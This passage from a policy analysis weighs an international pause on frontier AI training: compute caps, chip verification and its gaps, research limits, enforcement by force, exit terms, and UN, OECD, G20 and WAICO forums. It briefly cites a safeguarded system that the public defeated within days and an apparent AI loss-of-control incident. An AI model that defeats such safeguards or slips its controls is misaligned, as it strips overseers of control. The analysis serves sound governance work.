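Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better training methods cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP three years into a pause would produce a model as capable as one trained with 27 times as much compute at the start.

Better training methods would weaken the register just as much. Sixteen chips would need two years to train a model at the cap with the methods available when the treaty starts, but only 27 days to train an equally capable one with the methods available three years later. To limit capability as tightly by then, governments would have to cut the cap to about 4 × 10²² FLOP and track anything more powerful than six-tenths of one H100. Scher and colleagues share PauseAI's worry about consumer computers and think it would be wrong to monitor them.

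Progress also comes in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required computation by a factor of about seven on its own. A jump like that would bring almost two years of average progress at once, perhaps with no warning to the people who set the cap.

The threefold figure describes a period when researchers could experiment on ever larger clusters. A pause would probably slow progress, since researchers need compute to test their ideas. But AI systems that help with research could speed it up, so a treaty needs a quick way to change its thresholds. Miotti proposes that the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, but does not say how they would vote. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their technical body lower the cap at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the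 United States and China both approved it.

Growth in computing hardware also weakens a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a deal between two rival countries in which either might secretly resume development. As compute grows during the pause, a country that cheats reaches the frozen frontier sooner, and the other has less time to respond. In one worked example, cooperation is sustainable only through month 18.9. That figure is specific to the example and should not guide negotiators, but the mechanism is a good reason to limit chip production during a pause, as Article VI would allow.

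### What inspectors could see, and what they could miss

To check a pause, inspectors have to find the chips and then establish what the chips are being used for. The second task is easier while the treaty bans only large-scale training, because training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. Slow connections between groups of chips would therefore make a large training run very inefficient but still let a company run finished models for its customers.

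| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records and monitoring of chip factories | Where new chips go | Smuggled chips, and a secret factory |
| Satellite images and electricity data | Large data centres | Small clusters, or a centre disguised as a smelter |
| Visits and tamper-proof cameras | Whether declared chips are present and in use | Sites nobody has declared |
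| Slow links between groups of chips | That large-scale training is impractical there | New training methods that need less communication |
| Traffic records and repeat runs of declared work | Whether an owner's account of its work is true | Chips outside the monitored building |
| Security features inside chips | Location and activity, from a distance | Tampering by a state that owns the chips |
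| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and forbidden research | Small, loyal teams |

Larger data centres are easier to find. One H100 draws about as much power as an average American home, so a centre with 100,000 of them uses as much as a city. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites with as few as 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. In a talk on an earlier version of the draft, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, Scher (2025) worried that the United States and China might each "siphon a bit off to the side" before the inspectors arrived.

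New chips are easier to track. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the lithography machines that print them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video inspections of data centres, short-notice requests for buyers to return particular chips, and audits of the capacity that cloud companies provide to each customer. All three would help the United States enforce its existing export controls and would test methods that a later agreement might need.

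Researchers have made progress on checking declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a scheme in which a device records a timestamped fingerprint of all the data entering and leaving a data centre. The owner must later show that its declared tasks would have produced the same traffic. This could expose hidden work inside the building, but the paper does not cover undeclared chips elsewhere. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of enforcement mechanisms, does not cover consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, or whether anyone could use them to break an agreement.

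Chips with built-in monitoring would reduce the need for resident inspectors. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop versions that could withstand tampering by a capable state, plus more time to build or refit the chips. Until then, inspectors would have to stay on site, and any chips they could not check would have to be switched off.

All of this becomes harder once dangerous models exist. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments would then have to monitor the use of models as well as their training, even on small clusters capable of running one. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that existing systems did not obviously seem capable enough to advance the creation of superintelligence by themselves. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and the growing use of AI in AI research make that assumption much less safe.

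### Limits on research

To keep the cap from eroding, Article VIII of Scher and colleagues' treaty restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on spreading training across many small sites and on improving AI chips. Work on specific uses, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Miotti's treaty has no such restriction and relies on lowering the thresholds.

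Each country would need an agency to keep in touch with researchers and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview scientists who had worked on forbidden subjects, track where they worked, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. The field's small size makes this more practical. The drafters estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom only hundreds are critical to frontier development.

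Still, an idea is much easier to hide than a data centre. Scher called verifying a research ban "one of our big question marks" and described the methods as a kitchen-sink approach. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that AI research is likely to be automated, which would make watching people less useful. In the United States, a ban on publishing better training methods would also certainly end up in court. The government has treated some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether that is compatible with free speech.

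For a short pause, a government might reasonably accept some weakening of the cap and leave research unrestricted. At the estimated rate, the cap would lose about two-thirds of its force over twelve months, which a lower starting cap could offset. But the drafters expect a halt that could last decades, and no starting cap would remain effective that long.

### Disputes, penalties and force

Miotti's treaty has few provisions for dealing with cheating. Parties would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and they would report suspected development of highly dangerous AI to the Security Council, where any permanent member could veto action. The treaty would enter into force 60 days after a second state ratified it, so Malta and Kiribati could bring it into force without affecting any frontier developer.

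In the other draft, a government accused of a breach would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Executive Council could then demand more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action. It could also order a challenge inspection of a suspected site, and the host government would have to open the site within 24 hours.

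The draft treaty's weakness is how its Council votes. The Council would act only by consensus, and its founding members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had cheated. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft cites as its model for these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes against it. A pause treaty could copy that rule, though Washington and Beijing might then refuse to join. The draft relies instead on each of them using its own intelligence services to watch the other. The two could also amend the treaty without the consent of the remaining parties, which would be hard to justify to the developing countries that already complain of exclusion.

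As a last resort, Article XII would let any party take "Protective Actions" if there were credible evidence that a country or group was trying to build superintelligence. These could include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The party should normally try sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council first. It would have to publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, keep civilian harm low where practical, and annex no territory. Other parties would promise not to retaliate.

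This article applies more widely than its subject suggests, because under Article II anyone who develops AI beyond the limits without permission "shall be assumed" to be aiming at superintelligence. A country that trained a model slightly above 10²⁴ FLOP, which many companies had already done by 2025, could therefore become a target.

The drafters base this power on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence against an armed attack. A training run that might lead to a dangerous system some years later falls far short of an armed attack, even for lawyers who accept self-defence against an imminent one. The parties couldn't solve this by agreeing that a strike was not aggression, because a treaty cannot take away the rights of a state outside it and the Charter prevails over other treaties. A strike on a state outside the treaty would probably be illegal without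 the Security Council's authorisation.

### When would the pause end, and who would decide?

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares the exit clauses of earlier treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement. Most of the clauses set out how a dissatisfied member could leave, and none included a condition that would show the treaty had achieved its purpose and end it for everyone. A pause treaty would need such a condition, because supporters of a pause promise that development will resume once it is safe.

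The conditions for ending a pause that are easiest to check are the worst measures of safety. A five-year limit is easy to verify, but the passage of time doesn't show whether the risk has fallen, and developers could spend the last year preparing to restart at full speed. A period without serious AI accidents would be weak evidence of safety, because the pause itself keeps more dangerous systems from being built. Someone who wanted the pause to continue could also stage an accident. Progress in safety research is the most accurate measure Finke considers, but experts would disagree about how much was enough.

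Tests can also mislead. Finke describes a system that paid testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours, but no single tester defeated it on all ten test cases. When its developers opened the test to the public, several people defeated it on all ten within five days.

Finke would keep the cap in place and leave the conditions for raising it to be settled later. The treaty would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose these conditions. They would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would have to approve the conditions, so that the organisation could not impose rules that were too lax or too strict. If the parties could not agree by the end of the term, they could extend the treaty by two years or terminate it.

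A deadline gives bargaining power to whoever prefers what happens if talks deadlock. Under Finke's plan, a government that wanted to resume development could presumably refuse both the conditions and the extension and wait for the treaty to lapse. Scher and colleagues' agreement has no end date, so the advantage goes to whichever of the United States and China wants to continue the pause. Their suggested conditions for lifting it include a years-long record of solving safety problems and expert consensus that the methods work. Miotti leaves the decision to the future agency, which could lift the threshold once it had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely. Until governments created that agency, it would be unclear who held the power.

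A country can also end its own pause by leaving the treaty. Miotti requires six months' notice. Finke recommends four months, about the fastest a company has built a frontier data centre, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. Scher and colleagues require twelve months, and the departing state would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters. A state determined to resume development would have little reason to comply with the chip requirement, and strict terms may keep cautious governments from joining.

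### Pressure on countries outside the treaty

The United States and China would both have to join for the longer draft to work, since they govern it. Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States paused, it might have about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Gan's model suggests a somewhat longer lead, because a follower learns partly from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes. Either way, a treaty without China would depend on outside pressure, which governments can apply in four main ways.

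Export controls are the most direct measure. Under Article VI, parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to any state outside the treaty. They could also stop outsiders from renting chips through the cloud. This would be enough for most countries, which cannot make advanced chips themselves, but China can make some. Scher and colleagues describe its domestic supply chain as "emerging" and estimate that smugglers had already brought in between 100,000 and one million H100s. Even 1,000 of those, working together, could reach the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days. A chip embargo might prevent China from matching the largest American data centres, but it could not enforce the cap in China. Controls on manufacturing equipment would have more effect in the long run, because AI chips typically last only a few years and China would have to keep replacing them.

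Parties could exclude a country from their markets even if it makes its own chips. They could restrict trade in other goods, freeze assets or refuse visas, much as the United States threatened the driftnet fleets with an import ban. Trade restrictions would hurt China's large export industries, but its AI developers could continue to use domestic chips and sell to customers at home. China could also retaliate against countries that rely on its goods, and some of them would probably leave the treaty before China joined it.

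The Montreal Protocol offers a more precise model. From 1990 its parties banned imports of the main ozone-depleting chemicals from countries that had not joined, and from 1993 they banned exports to them. Staying out meant losing suppliers and customers, but a country that followed the rules without joining could be exempt. An AI treaty could ban trade with non-parties in chips and in AI services that run on models trained above the cap. Extending the ban to software or medicines that companies had developed with such a model would be much harder, because the product might show no sign of it. The Montreal parties gave up a similar plan for goods made with the chemicals but not containing them.

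A trade clause of this kind would take foreign customers away from Chinese chipmakers but leave them their home market. More money is also at stake than with ozone-depleting chemicals. Scher put the market for the main ones at about $10 billion and the total value of Nvidia's shares at $4 trillion. Comparing a market's size with a company's share value exaggerates the difference, but it is large on any measure. Unlike the chemical companies, frontier developers have no substitutes to sell.

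The exemption for non-members that comply would be especially useful for Taiwan. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts international inspections of its nuclear sites under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for inspecting its chip factories.

Benefits may persuade more governments than threats would. Members could own AI chips and run existing models under supervision, while non-members would lose access to new ones. Miotti's treaty promises to share the gains from safe AI but leaves the details to later talks. Poorer countries would have good reason to insist on those details before signing.

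China makes its own chips, so access to foreign ones is less attractive to it, and the treaty's main benefit for China would be that American companies stop too. Finke estimates the American lead at about seven months. The longer draft would also give China an equal say over the rules. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan gives up America's technological lead, which is one reason the United States might refuse the terms most likely to attract China. They suggest building up to the agreement in stages, starting with joint declarations, secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs. The incident channel the two governments announced in September 2026 resembles one of those early steps.

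### Could coercion start a war?

A treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe could cause one if its members attacked a country that refused to join. A nuclear-armed government might treat a strike on its valuable data centres as the start of a larger war. The evidence used to justify an attack could also be wrong. The drafters cite the disarmament of Iraq in the 1990s and the 1998 bombing of the country as precedents, but in 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. Training runs leave fewer physical traces than weapons factories, so mistakes would be at least as likely.

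Scher and colleagues reply that the danger exists whether or not a treaty mentions it. They regard superintelligence built anywhere as a threat to everyone, and they expect leaders who shared that belief to use force whatever the treaty's terms. They argue that written rules would warn potential violators, limit the targets and oblige the attacker to stop once the threat had gone. They present force as a last resort that should rarely be necessary if the threat of force is credible.

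This is a reasonable argument for having rules about force, but it works only if the target shares the drafters' view of superintelligence. A government that sees its AI programme as ordinary industry or national defence would regard the strike as an ordinary attack, not one covered by the promise not to retaliate. North Korea, the drafters' own example, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons despite UN sanctions, and another determined state may respond to pressure in the same way.

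Finke assumes a treaty without such powers, under which countries comply mainly to protect their reputations. That greatly reduces the risk of war over enforcement. However, if an outsider came close to the frontier, the members could respond by giving four months' notice and starting training again.

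## Would the OECD, GPAI or another forum serve better than the General Assembly?

No other forum could impose a pause on the United States and China, and several leave one of them out. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has more experience of AI policy than the General Assembly, but China is not a member. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) merged into the OECD's work in 2024, so governments no longer have to choose between those two. The G20 and the AI summits include both the United States and China, but they work by consensus, so either government could block a call for a pause there, which neither could do in the Assembly. The other forums are better suited to the technical work behind a pause than to calling for one.

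### The OECD, GPAI and the G7

The OECD had 38 member countries in 2024, most of them wealthy. Its members adopted a Recommendation on AI in 2019 and revised it in 2024. Under these OECD AI Principles, systems should respect human rights, be safe and transparent, and have somebody accountable for them. Under the revised text, there should also be ways to override, repair or decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. A government could follow that advice by switching off a faulty model and still let its companies train larger ones.

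The Principles are voluntary, but the OECD Council can also adopt Decisions that bind every member that does not abstain, a legal power the Assembly lacks. The Council used one in 1973 to restrict polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), a group of toxic industrial chemicals. A Decision could in theory require members to cap training runs. But any member can block one, so the United States could prevent it, and it would not bind China, which is not a member.

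The OECD's main advantage is expertise. It has permanent staff who work on AI policy, and the European Union's AI Act defines an AI system much as the OECD does. The staff also track AI incidents through news reports and have drafted a common format for reporting them. A pause would need similar work to define a training run and decide how developers should declare one.

Canada and France proposed GPAI in 2018, and it began work in 2020 with 15 founding members, including the European Union. Its experts wrote reports on subjects such as data governance and the future of work. The 2024 merger made the OECD countries and six others, including India and Brazil, equal members of a combined partnership of 44. China never joined, and when the United States joined, its chief technology officer at the time, Michael Kratsios, presented the partnership as a counterweight to China's use of technology.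 Beijing would therefore hardly see it as neutral ground for negotiating a pause.

The G7 is a group of seven rich democracies, and the European Union also takes part. It can act quickly because its members are few and broadly allied. Its leaders started the Hiroshima process on AI in May 2023, and by the end of October they had a code of conduct for developers of advanced systems. Under the code, companies should test their models, protect them from theft and share information about incidents, but it sets no limit on training.

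Since February 2025 the OECD has run a reporting framework for the code. Companies answer a questionnaire about how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers without auditing them. About 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, took part in the first round, but no leading Chinese developer did. Governments could add questions about planned training runs, which would provide part of the reporting system that a pause needs. They would still need a way to check the answers and bring in Chinese companies.

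### Where both powers take part

The G20 comprises 19 countries, including the United States, China, India and Russia, plus the European Union and the African Union. In 2019 its leaders, including China's, endorsed AI principles drawn from those the OECD had written without China. The OECD could likewise draft a technical definition of frontier training for the G20 to endorse.

The G20 has no founding treaty, permanent secretariat or power to bind its members, and the country holding the presidency shapes the agenda. The United States holds the presidency in 2026 and chose deregulation, energy and new technology as its themes. Britain takes over for 2027, which gives supporters of common safety rules a friendlier host, but any agreement would still need American consent.

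The AI summits have had a similar mix of participants. China and the United States both signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023. China also signed the closing statement in Paris in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. More than 80 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration in February 2026, but its commitments were voluntary.

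The summits' most relevant result came from Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below them. This is a conditional pause, though each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its models exceed them.

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. An interim version appeared six months later. However, the summits have no permanent staff to follow up on earlier promises, and each host can change the agenda.

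### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. They included Russia, Brazil and ten African countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The agreement had 38 founding members by the time China became the first to ratify it in November, La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale* reported. No G7 or EU country was among the original signatories (The Business Times' *Waico*). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* describes WAICO as a counterpart to GPAI aimed at developing countries, although Brazil and Serbia belong to both.

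The WAICO agreement takes effect after three ratifications, and any state may apply to join. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that WAICO's Council will seek consensus and, if that fails, decide by two-thirds of the members present and voting. A quorum is two-thirds of all members. If all 38 founding members ratify, 26 must attend, and 18 votes would be enough if all 26 voted. China therefore has no formal veto, though it will have considerable influence as host and main promoter.

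Magliveras thinks WAICO could produce binding rules on AI without a separate treaty. But the functions he lists suggest a focus on cooperation: matching suppliers with users, building skills, aligning technical standards and encouraging open-source development. The agreement also limits WAICO to civilian AI.

Most WAICO members want more access to AI. At its first summit in Beijing, Iran's delegates asked for affordable access to computing power and models and proposed a department for AI ethics, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. WAICO might persuade developing countries that safety rules need not exclude them. It is a poor place to ask American companies to stop, because the United States is not a member.

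### What the UN's own bodies may do

The General Assembly already has two AI bodies, and governments deliberately gave both narrow powers. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets their mandates and limits both to non-military AI.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They summarise existing research in an annual report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and can also write briefs on particular subjects. The Panel can therefore report that safeguards are falling behind, but it cannot recommend a pause. If a resolution made the end of a pause depend on the Panel's judgement, the Assembly would probably have to change the Panel's mandate.

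The Panel gave that warning about safeguards in its preliminary report, about a week before the July 2026 Dialogue, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The Panel's September brief on the Hugging Face attack is probably more useful for a pause resolution, because delegates can discuss a specific loss of control without agreeing on long-term forecasts.

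The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society that lasts up to two days. It cannot adopt rules. Its two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary. More than 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries attended the first meeting, in Geneva, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The main themes included gaps in access, the protection of children and human rights.

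EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, found that governments did not share a starting point. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay based their statements on human rights law, while the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights. The scholars thought universal access to AI was the only theme that might lead to commitments. They found very little in the statements about where governments could prevent AI development from endangering peace.

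The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, has a slightly stronger mandate. Its co-chairs must hold talks between governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. Those will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital policy that UN members adopted in 2024. The review takes place during the Assembly's 82nd session, from September 2027 to September 2028, and the Assembly may then reconsider the terms of the Panel and the Dialogue. It could let the Panel recommend measures or let the Dialogue negotiate, but a hostile majority could also weaken both bodies or let them lapse.

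### How the autonomous weapons talks stalled

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In 2021 a review conference failed to agree on negotiations for binding rules, mainly because Russia and the United States objected. The conference referred the subject back to experts and declared that the convention was still the right forum, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*, but campaigners called the process a dead end.

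The next review conference, in November 2026, went much the same way. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting negotiations on a binding instrument. Nearly 100 states wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Russia's procedural objections had already forced the chair to cancel several formal meetings. After all-night talks, the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. That accord may not be binding, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

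Consensus gave the opponents power over the timetable as well as the text, because they could always agree to another round of talks instead of rejecting the subject. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling the result a "significant achievement". Consensus keeps the main military powers in the talks, but supporters of a ban have had to accept years of delay in return.

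Moving the talks to the General Assembly would remove that power to block. In 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria prevented consensus at the final negotiating conference for the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. Its sponsors took it to the Assembly, which adopted it five days after consensus failed, by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. China abstained but joined in 2020. The United States voted in favour and signed, but never ratified it.

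In 1996 the General Assembly adopted the treaty banning all nuclear test explosions over India's objection, but it couldn't make India join. India had blocked the text at the Conference on Disarmament, so Australia brought it to the Assembly, where it passed by 158 votes to 3. The treaty has never entered into force because 44 named states must ratify it first, and several of them, including India, China and the United States, have not.

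A pause is further behind than either of those treaties was, because governments have no negotiated text to take to the Assembly. A sponsor could still learn from the autonomous weapons talks to avoid any forum where the United States or China can prolong discussion indefinitely without a decision.

| Forum | Members | Both the United States and China? | Strongest formal tool | Expertise | AI output so far |
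|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, with GPAI | 44 in the combined partnership, 2024 | No, China is outside | Binding Decisions, for OECD members that do not abstain | Strong, with permanent staff | AI Principles and company reports |
| G7 | 7 countries and the EU | No, China is outside | Political agreement | Relies on the OECD and national agencies | Code of conduct, 2023 |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Yes | Political agreement by consensus | Relies on other organisations | AI principles, 2019 |
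| AI summits | Varies with the host | Usually | Political agreement | Scientific report on AI safety | Declarations and company promises |
| WAICO | 38 founding members | No, the United States is outside | Council decisions, with untested legal force | Still to be built | Founding agreement, 2026 |
| CCW | 128 parties | Yes | Binding protocols, agreed by consensus | Strong on weapons, little on civilian AI | No binding rules on autonomous weapons |
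| General Assembly | 193 | Yes | Recommendations, adopted by vote | Scientific Panel | Resolutions, the Panel and the Dialogue |

### The case for the Assembly

The Assembly's clearest advantage is that it includes every UN member state. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), based on UN material for the Dialogue, notes that the countries most exposed to AI's consequences have had the least say in its rules. Critics can reply that almost none of those countries has a frontier developer, so their votes would not stop any training runs.

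A pause limited to the countries that now lead in AI would encourage companies to build data centres elsewhere. A Gulf state with cheap energy and plenty of capital might welcome them, but its government would find hosting them harder to defend if it had already voted for a worldwide pause. A General Assembly resolution would not prevent the move, but it would set the same expectation for possible hosts before any of them had a stake in a project.

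Supporters also appeal to legitimacy. At WAICO's launch, Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). A request from the Assembly would be harder to dismiss as protection for Western companies than the same request from the G7.

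One vote per state is an imperfect measure of world opinion, however. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion, and many governments do not face free elections. Governments' priorities can also differ from those of other groups in UN debates. IT-Online reported that in written submissions before the Dialogue, governments were the only group that put capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first. The Assembly can therefore show what governments will support, but a sponsor should be careful about claiming that it speaks for humanity.

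The lack of a veto also helps, because the Assembly can record a majority for a pause even if both AI powers vote against it. But states accepted voting without a veto because the results do not bind them. The vote would therefore be more useful to a sponsor who mainly wants to isolate the countries that refuse than to one who needs those countries to stop.

### The case against it

The UN is often slow. UN members decided to create the Scientific Panel in September 2024, agreed its terms eleven months later, and received a preliminary report in the summer of 2026. The process took 21 months, compared with six for the interim report that the Bletchley summit commissioned. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Annalena Baerbock, then the Assembly's president, as saying that finding agreement among 193 members was "almost impossible".

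Most of that delay came from designing a new institution by consensus. A short resolution that created no new body could move faster, especially if its sponsor was willing to call a vote. According to Donmez, Baerbock has also argued that coalitions across regions can act without waiting for all 193 members. A coalition could begin with its own members and bring its text to the Assembly later.

The General Assembly cannot enforce a pause, but neither can the G7, the G20 or the summits, and an OECD Decision would apply only to OECD members. The Assembly's lack of enforcement powers is therefore not a reason to prefer any of these forums.

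American opposition is a more serious problem. Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2025, a year before he dismissed a pause there, that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). Tony Oweke, the former adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that any UN role beyond hosting frank discussions depended on convincing Washington and its allies, which he called "an extremely uphill task."

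Changing forum would remove only part of this opposition. The United States works with the OECD and the G7 on voluntary principles because they leave American companies free to develop AI. It would have the same reason to reject a pause in those forums, and the consensus rule would let it block the proposal. In the Assembly, it would at least have to vote against the text in public. A later administration might prefer to work through the OECD, so officials there could prepare definitions and reporting forms in the meantime.

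Critics also worry that a large membership dilutes any text. Delegations could add provisions on child protection, copyright, open-source software and funding for computing centres until the pause was one paragraph among thirty. The usual remedy is a short resolution with a single request. Some additions may be worth accepting, such as access to existing models, but an exemption for any project that served economic or social development would defeat the purpose of the training limit, because the developer of almost any general-purpose model could claim it.

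### Should the United States and China agree first?

Most of the leading developers are in these two countries, so no pause can work if both refuse it. Talks between the two would also be easier to keep confidential, which matters when the subjects include chip stocks and military uses. Their existing dialogue on AI has so far produced a channel for incidents but no limits on training. Some diplomats might conclude that the UN should not get involved until the two governments agree.

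Nuclear testing gives that view some support. In November 1962 the Assembly asked the nuclear powers to stop all tests by 1 January 1963, but they missed the deadline. The following July the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in about ten days to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. Fear after the Cuban missile crisis probably influenced them much more than the resolution did.

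The same history shows the limits of a deal between the leading countries. France and China, which were still developing their own weapons, refused to join the test ban. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. If the United States and China now agreed on a compute cap just above their existing models, countries that hoped to catch up might refuse too. A larger forum would give them a chance to ask for access, inspection results and a date for review.

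A US-China agreement is therefore necessary for an effective pause, but the Assembly can act before there is one. It could welcome the existing dialogue, ask both governments to discuss training limits, and request a progress report within a year. Both governments would find this much easier to accept than an immediate halt. If the talks failed, other countries would have an official record of the failure and a stronger case for calling again for an immediate halt.

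Timing is still a risk, because a hostile vote in the middle of delicate talks might lead one side to suspend them, particularly if the other had lobbied for the text. The sponsor should ask both governments privately what kind of resolution would help, without letting either postpone it indefinitely.

### Could the forums divide the work?

Some AI diplomacy already takes place outside the General Assembly. The Center on International Cooperation describes it as moving simultaneously through coalitions of like-minded states, the US-China deal and the UN's universal processes. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told Stokel-Walker that governments should deal with AI nationally or regionally where they can. She wants the UN to concentrate on problems that cross borders, such as detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them.

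For a pause, the OECD could define large training runs and design the forms for declaring them. National AI safety institutes could write the tests that developers must pass before resuming. The Scientific Panel could assess what those tests show about the general state of AI safety. The United States and China could negotiate the cap and the most sensitive inspections, and the G20 could bring in other countries with large technology industries. The Assembly could ask for the pause, keep it under review and open any later treaty to every state.

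This plan would require China to trust definitions the OECD wrote without it. China accepted such a text when it endorsed the G20's 2019 AI principles, though those principles required very little of it. For a compute cap, Chinese experts would probably have to help write the definitions. The Panel might host that work, or the OECD could invite the experts without making China a member.

Finding a forum for military AI would be harder. The Panel, the Dialogue and WAICO may deal only with civilian systems, and the OECD does not work on defence, so a developer could avoid all four by calling its training run a defence project. The First Committee or the US-China talks would have to cover military systems.

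Governments could also use the division of work as an excuse for delay. A government could tell the Assembly to wait for the OECD's definitions, then tell the OECD to wait for the United States and China. Governments did something similar at the 2021 conference on autonomous weapons, where they failed to agree but still insisted that it was the right forum. A resolution could make this harder by setting a deadline for each task and returning the pause to the Assembly's agenda the following year, whether or not the other forums had finished.
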